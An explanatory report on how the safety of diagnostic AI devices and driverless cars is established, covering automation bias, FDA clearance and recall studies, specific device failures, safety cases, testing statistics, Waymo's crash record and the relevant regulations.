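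The researchers had the model rate its confidence and also tried combining five answers to the same question. Even then, its confidence never fell below about 54 per cent, including when it was wrong, so a rule that referred every case below 50 per cent would have referred none. Abstaining on the least confident cases raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false recommendations, only from 0.62 to 0.73. Newer models may give more accurate confidence ratings, but a hospital would have to test this for each model and task.

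### The clinician as a fallback

Referral works only if the clinician's judgement is independent of the machine's. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it, weakens that independence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

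| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 30 per cent error rate was probably far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Such frequent mistakes might have made the radiologists suspicious, so rarer ones could be even harder to catch.

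Other studies have produced mixed results. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The pilot contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and followed it more often when it was correct. Errors may be easier to recognise for specialists looking at familiar images. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong.

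These results suggest that a system that abstains should also hide its tentative answer. If it refers a scan with the note "probably normal, low confidence", the radiologist may simply agree. Hiding the answer cannot help with the cases the system clears, because no radiologist looks at them. A treating doctor may also stop investigating after a normal report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

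Too many referrals cause a different problem, alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones. In the earlier screening example, where 1 per cent of people had cancer, about 11 of every 12 positive results were false alarms. Socrates and colleagues warn that incorrect drug recommendations could also cause alert fatigue and take up the time the system was supposed to save.

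Nash and colleagues cite a 30 per cent shortage of radiologists in the UK and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. British rules require a human to sign each report, so autonomous reporting is illegal. If the law allowed it, radiologists would read fewer X-rays, but the remaining ones would be harder and more tiring.

Suppose a department receives 300 X-rays a day and can read 250, so its backlog grows by 50 a day. A system with the same coverage as the one in the Danish study would clear about 26, and the backlog would grow by only 24. But if the remaining X-rays took 10 per cent longer to read, the department could read only 227 a day, and the backlog would grow by 47, almost as fast as without the system.

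Autonomous reporting also removes a routine check on quality, because radiologists no longer read the X-rays that the system clears. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 normal reports is wrong, they would have to read about 3,000 X-rays without finding an error. At 26 cleared X-rays a day, that would mean reading every one for nearly four months.

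## Recalls and failures of authorised diagnostic AI

Few manufacturers of diagnostic AI run a trial like the one for diabetic eye screening, because US rules usually do not require one. Some faults are therefore discovered only after hospitals start using a device.

### What US authorisation establishes

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows the FDA that the new device is "substantially equivalent" in technology and intended use to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. It does not always have to test the new device on patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in August 2024. Of these, 877 (97.1 per cent) took the 510(k) route. Another 22 took the De Novo route,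 which is for new kinds of device and requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. For 218 they stated that they had not done one, and for 180 it is unclear from the public summary whether they had. Only 12 of the 505 studies were explicitly described as randomised trials, and 259 had no description of their design. The FDA may have seen more evidence than is in these summaries, but a hospital choosing a device has only the summaries.

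Performance can also decline along a chain of comparisons. Suppose the first device detects 90 per cent of tumours, and each successor detects 2 percentage points fewer than its predicate, a difference reviewers accept as small. The fifth successor then detects only 80 per cent. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* raises the concern that many predicates lack rigorous clinical validation. Windecker and colleagues add that a device may still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

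Device makers also carry out "verification and validation". Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a device meets its written requirements, and validation means confirming that it suits its intended use. Neither term refers to mathematical proof, and the evidence usually comes from tests. If a network must detect 85 per cent of tumours, engineers might run it on 200 scans with tumours and find that it detects 180. The device passes, and the true rate for similar patients probably lies between 85 and 93 per cent. Engineers can only test this requirement, because nobody can write "detects tumours" as a formal property.

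A test result applies to the version tested. In its review of Caption Health's heart-ultrasound software, the FDA notes that the deep-learning algorithm was "locked prior to validation". The developers stopped changing it before the final test, so they could not adjust it to fit the test cases. A later change to the software around the algorithm can still mean that the result no longer applies.

Generative AI devices are harder to compare with a predicate device, because one model may answer many kinds of question. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

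### Two studies of recalls

A recall of a medical device may remove it from use or correct it in place, often with a software update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3 per cent of those studied. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault in three products can produce three events.

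Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a neural network is unlikely to cause. In 79 cases (43.4 per cent), the recall came within a year of authorisation, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That percentage is a share of recalls, and 96.6 per cent of devices had no recall in their first year.

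Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the rules do not require them. He suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if no public evidence supports the device.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found weaker evidence for this link. They followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. They also searched US problem reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

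The study reports hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 for a feature means that, at any given time, a device with that feature that has not yet been recalled is twice as likely to be recalled as a comparable device without it.

| Feature of the device | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combines software with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| Problem reported in European notices only | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
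| Problem with how people used it | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Problem report with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
| No information on whether a clinical study took place | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

Manufacturers had recalled 7.2 per cent of the devices without information on clinical studies, compared with 2.6 per cent of those with a reported study. The adjusted ratio of 1.39 is much smaller than the raw figures suggest, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still list missing study information as a risk factor because they required only an 80 per cent probability that the ratio was above 1. With 43 recalls and more than 30 possible factors, they used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards 1, so the true effect could be larger.

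Hardware may explain part of the difference between the studies. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, and 2.1 per cent of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for hardware. If makers of scanners and monitors are less likely to report clinical studies, hardware problems may have caused some of the recalls linked to missing studies.

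The ratio for European notices also needs careful interpretation. Manufacturers issue these notices when they correct a device, so a notice and a US recall may concern the same fault. In that case, the notice is another announcement of the recall rather than a predictor of it.

### What recall counts leave out

A recall requires someone to notice a fault. Every user notices a blank screen, but a tumour that the software missed may go unnoticed until the patient returns with symptoms. A poor diagnostic network can therefore go years without a recall. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

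Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53.2 per cent of the devices in that study but accounted for 91.8 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. The difference may also reflect company size, because faults are more likely to be noticed in products that are used more. A fault that appears once in 10,000 scans would appear about 100 times in a million scans. Large companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints. The study did not adjust for the number of scans, so it cannot separate these explanations.

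The FDA's official recall causes are too broad to show how often the network itself was at fault. Chen, Teng and colleagues found in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that FDA records attribute 68 of 162 recalls to "software design" and list another 37 as still under investigation. "Software design" could mean a badly trained network or an error in the code that opens image files. One recall, described in the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022), concerned retinal software whose AI features may have lacked authorisation, and did not involve wrong results.

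Reports of individual incidents are more common but even harder to interpret. According to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), the FDA received at least 1,401 reports about devices that use AI between 2021 and October 2025. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, had misidentified parts of a fetus, though without harm to a patient. The software's owner replied that the report did not indicate a safety problem. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail and cannot by themselves establish blame.

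### A recording at the wrong rate

Some recall records contain enough detail to locate the fault. *FDA recall Z-2777-2026* (2026) concerns Emano Flow, a smartphone app that uses the sound of urination to estimate a patient's flow rate. A weak flow can be a sign of a blockage. The developers had trained the model on audio with 44,100 samples per second, but between 22 March and 29 May 2026 the app recorded 48,000 per second.

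Software that expects 44,100 samples per second but receives 48,000 treats a ten-second recording as 10.9 seconds long, and every tone seems about 8 per cent lower. The estimates of flow and volume were usually too high, so a patient with a weak flow could have looked healthier than he was. The network was running as trained, but its input had changed. The FDA lists the cause as a change in the software's design.

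### Heart rhythms that nobody reviewed

The most serious of these cases involved a Philips monitoring service for patients who wear a heart monitor at home. Software analyses the recordings, technicians review the events it selects, and the service alerts the patient's doctor if necessary. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), one analysis step was switched off from July 2022 to July 2024. As a result, some events never reached a technician.

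FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* explains that the lost events included dangerous rhythms that the algorithm had correctly flagged, such as ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The agency knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. The notice does not describe the algorithm as a neural network, but events flagged by any neural network could be lost in the same way. A single copy of the software served 41,282 customers, so one wrong setting affected them all.

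### Stray frames in a heart scan

Caption Health's software estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. FDA (2020) cleared it in July 2020. Ten months later, the company recalled version 1.2.0, which was running on 15 systems. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021) attributes the recall to the software including unintended video frames in its analysis.

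If a heart chamber holds 120 millilitres when full and 60 after a beat, its ejection fraction is 50 per cent. If a stray frame made the full chamber seem to hold 150 millilitres, the result would rise to 60 per cent. The stray frames could also distort the image-quality score, which is meant to warn the user about a poor scan, so the measurement and its safeguard could fail together. Caption Health asked clinicians to review every result carefully until the update arrived.

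### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, developed a statistical model, simpler than a neural network, to calculate patients' risk of sepsis. The model did not go through FDA authorisation, and hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers published a large test of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examines the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 per cent). It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

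A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. The Michigan figures do not apply to that version. Its accuracy can also differ between hospitals, so each hospital still needs to test it locally, even if it performed well elsewhere.

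### Which checks could have caught the faults

The four failures call for different checks.

| Failure | Robustness proof | Software proof | Input check | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emano Flow | No | Yes, if the specification fixed the sampling rate | Yes | Possibly, with enough patients |
| Philips monitoring | No | Yes, if it covered every setting | No | Yes |
| Caption Health | No | Yes, if it covered the choice of frames | Yes, if it checked where each frame came from | Possibly |
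| Epic sepsis model | No | No | No | Yes |

Local robustness would not have helped in any of these cases. It concerns small changes to an input, but after one second the Emano recordings were 3,900 samples out of alignment with the input the model was designed for, and Caption Health's software added whole frames. In the Philips case, the fault came after the algorithm had flagged the events. The Epic model's scores could have been wrong even if small changes to its inputs barely affected them.

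For Emano Flow, the simplest remedy is a line of code that rejects any recording without the expected sampling rate. Monitoring would have taken longer to detect the fault. If the average peak flow is 15 millilitres per second, patients typically differ from it by 6, and the fault raises every reading by 8 per cent, the developers would need about 400 recordings from before the change and 400 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

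A software proof could have been more useful for Philips. Engineers could have required that every event meeting the criteria reach a technician, whatever the settings. A verifier would then have returned the disabled step as a counterexample, and the designers could have made that step impossible to switch off. Comparing the daily number of events that met the criteria with the number technicians reviewed would also have exposed the gap, without a proof.

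Only comparing the Epic model's predictions with patients' diagnoses could have revealed its weakness. A hospital can make that comparison within weeks for sepsis, because the disease develops quickly.

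## Combining proofs, trials and road data into a safety case

No single kind of check would reliably have caught all four faults in those diagnostic systems, so developers need several kinds of evidence. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo describes its safety case as a formal way to explain how it decides that its cars can drive on public roads without a human driver. The case includes the methods, measures and test results.

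The argument starts with one broad claim, which the developer divides into narrower ones until evidence can support each. Proofs suit claims that engineers can write as formulas, such as a limit on speed or dose. Nobody can write a claim like "detects pedestrians" as a formula, so tests and trials suit it better. Monitoring during use can find problems that nobody foresaw. Ghalan and colleagues, who verified the steering networks in fog, describe formal verification as a possible part of a safety case, not a substitute for one.

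### A sketch for a car

The broad claim might be that a driverless car poses no unreasonable risk on the city streets in its operational design domain. A developer could divide it like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never causes a collision if its distances are accurate and the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Control envelope with a machine-checked proof | Proof |
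| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² on every permitted road surface | Track tests on wet roads with worn tyres | Test |
| The software detects every road user in time and measures the distance to within 5 metres | Labelled recordings, simulation and track tests | Test |
| After any contact, the car stays still until a remote assistant releases it | Verification of the control code | Proof |
| Remote assistants answer within 30 seconds, even during a citywide power cut | Drills with simulated requests | Test |
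| The developer has not overlooked a serious hazard | Reports of crashes, near misses and traffic violations | Monitoring |

The collision proof assumes that the claims about brakes and distances are true. It cannot establish them, but it replaces a hard question about collisions with easier ones about braking and measurement. If engineers check 30,000 independent distance measurements and find no error above 5 metres, the rate of such errors is probably below one in 10,000.

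No evidence can fully support the last claim, but a developer can decide in advance how to respond when monitoring finds a problem. For example, it could decide to stop freeway driving after a second incident in a closed lane.

### A sketch for a screening device

For a device that looks for diabetic eye disease in primary care clinics, the claims might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
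| A photograph that fails the quality check never produces a negative result | Verification of the code around the network | Proof |
| The software rejects photographs from any camera model that is not on an approved list | Verification of the same code | Proof |
| The network detects at least 85 per cent of patients with more than mild disease | Comparison with expert readings | Trial |
| It does so for every approved camera and every large patient group | Separate results for each | Trial |
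| At least 90 per cent of referred patients see a specialist within a month | Appointment records | Monitoring |
| The network's accuracy does not decline | Specialists reread a random sample of negative results | Monitoring |

The proofs have a smaller role in the diagnostic system than in the car. They cover how the software handles a photograph or a result. The claim that matters most to patients is that the network finds the disease, and the evidence for that comes entirely from the trial.

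### How much testing is enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is about e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. This chance drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If no failure occurs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

3/n.

To show that a screening device misses fewer than one in 100 cases of severe eye disease, a trial would need about 300 patients with severe disease, and the device would have to detect all of them. If 2 per cent of the people screened have severe disease, the trial would have to enrol about 15,000 people.

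Fatal crashes are much rarer. At the motorway rate of one per 662 million kilometres, a developer would need about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal crash to show that its cars do better. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion kilometres, which is ten times the benchmark of 662 million.

The larger figure allows for some fatal crashes. A car twice as safe as a human driver would still average 1.5 fatal crashes in 2 billion kilometres, and would have none only 22 per cent of the time. Over 6.62 billion kilometres, it would average five, while a car at the human rate would average ten. Four or fewer would be evidence that a car is safer than a human driver, because a car at the human rate would have so few only 3 per cent of the time. The car that is twice as safe would still pass this test only 44 per cent of the time.

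The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but a thousand cars running the same software in the same storm are closer to one trial than a thousand.

### Why updates weaken the evidence

Crash data describe the software running when they were collected. Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026 the total for these cities was about 263 million, an increase of about 15 million miles a month.

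If Waymo installed a major update every month, each version would have only those 15 million miles as evidence. With no serious-injury crash in that distance, the upper bound on the rate of such crashes would be 0.20 per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21. For deaths, the bound would be about 16 times the average US rate.

Combining data from all software versions gives narrower confidence intervals but can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and a new version then drives 15 million miles at the human rate of 0.21. The combined rate rises only to about 0.02, which is still 90 per cent below the human rate.

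In Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Philip Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly combine data from different software versions, and that it evaluates each new release separately before using it.

A safety case lets the developer renew only the claims that depend on what an update changed. If an update changes only the planner, the brake tests still count, but the claims that depend on the planner have to be renewed. Such dependencies are easy to miss, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

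### Waymo's crash record

The largest comparison between robotaxis and human drivers comes from Waymo itself. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts, so the intervals below are approximations based on the crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
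|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The human benchmark comes from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For the "any injury" row, Waymo raises the human figure because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in that row would be about 74 per cent.

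The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The researchers had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and could not include its competitors, which publish little or no mileage.

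Waymo's measured safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo calculates a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urbanised area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, calculate 1.27. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below the first figure but only 47 per cent below the second. The second comparison is probably too harsh, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that police might never have recorded.

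Insurance claims suggest the same. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, that found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for its cars than for human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of newer cars.

### What the comparison leaves open

Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes for a clear comparison with the national death rate. Zipper reports that they had been involved in two in about 127 million miles, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that this rate is higher than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison also counts a crash between several vehicles fully against Waymo, while the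 national figure divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied crashes of automated cars from all companies and found that 28 per cent of driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44 per cent for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain Waymo's whole advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by 82 per cent too.

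Other objections concern what the figures represent. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Missy Cummings argues that companies should also disclose how much remote staff help the cars. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, notes that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark only partly addresses this. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

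Liu wants outsiders to test cars in controlled experiments. His team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, this way in simulation and on a test track (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for, and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that another company's cars are safe.

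### How a good average can hide a systematic failure

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still fail in the same way every time a particular situation arises. For example, a hypothetical fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, always drives past it, and hits a child once in 500 passes. Over 100 million miles, that causes 20 crashes that injure a child. If the fleet has 67 other injury crashes, its total of 87 is still 77 per cent below the 377 that human drivers would have had.

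Crash statistics miss many failures, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Software faults also spread further than one driver's mistakes, because a single release can introduce the same fault, such as failing to stop for school buses, into thousands of cars overnight.

Automated cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes, at 19 to 56 per cent of their share among human drivers, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 23 to 46 per cent of the human figure. A list of hazards based on how people crash could therefore omit some that matter for automated cars.

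For these reasons, a safety case needs a separate claim for each serious hazard as well as one for average performance. The same applies to a screening device, because it might detect 87 per cent of disease overall but almost none in photographs from one type of camera.

### What standards and laws require

Ghalan and colleagues list four standards for automated vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken, such as a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. Ghalan and colleagues add that these standards depend on engineers being able to list the ways a system may fail, which is hardest for the end-to-end networks that drive best.

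The other main rules are the UN regulation on automated driving adopted in June 2026, the FDA's guidance on AI devices, and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. None of the seven requires a formal proof for a neural network.

| Rule | Formal proof | Fail-safes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Recommended for software units at the two highest risk levels | After a fault, safety mechanisms must bring the car to a safe state or keep it in one |
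| ISO 21448 | Not required | Remedies include restricting the function and handing control to a person |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not required, but can support the safety argument | Monitors and backup components can reduce the risk from an AI component |
| UL 4600 | Accepted, as the standard prescribes no particular method | The safety case must cover responses to faults and to leaving the operational design domain |
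| UN regulation | Not required | The car needs a fallback for when it cannot continue |
| FDA guidance | Not requested | No general duty to abstain, but manufacturers should explain how they control risks |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned | Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness |

Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer must present a safety case, pass audits and tests, and report on how its cars perform in use. A proof could support the safety case but could not replace the driving tests.

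The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report test results for different patient groups and plan how they will monitor a device after sale. Under separate guidance on updates, a manufacturer can describe future changes and the tests that each change must pass. If the FDA authorises this plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan commits the manufacturer to new tests, but it does not make old test results valid for a new version.

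Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but does not set a number. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review notes that the second group includes medical devices.

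By contrast, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars and other products covered by one list of EU laws, which includes those on vehicle approval. Article 15 is not among them, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules.

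The date for medical devices could also matter less. The Commission may limit the Act's requirements where a product's own safety law protects people equally well, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A device already on the market in August 2028 will have to meet Article 15 only if its design changes significantly after that. Many of today's diagnostic networks may therefore never have to comply with Article 15, though medical device law will still apply.
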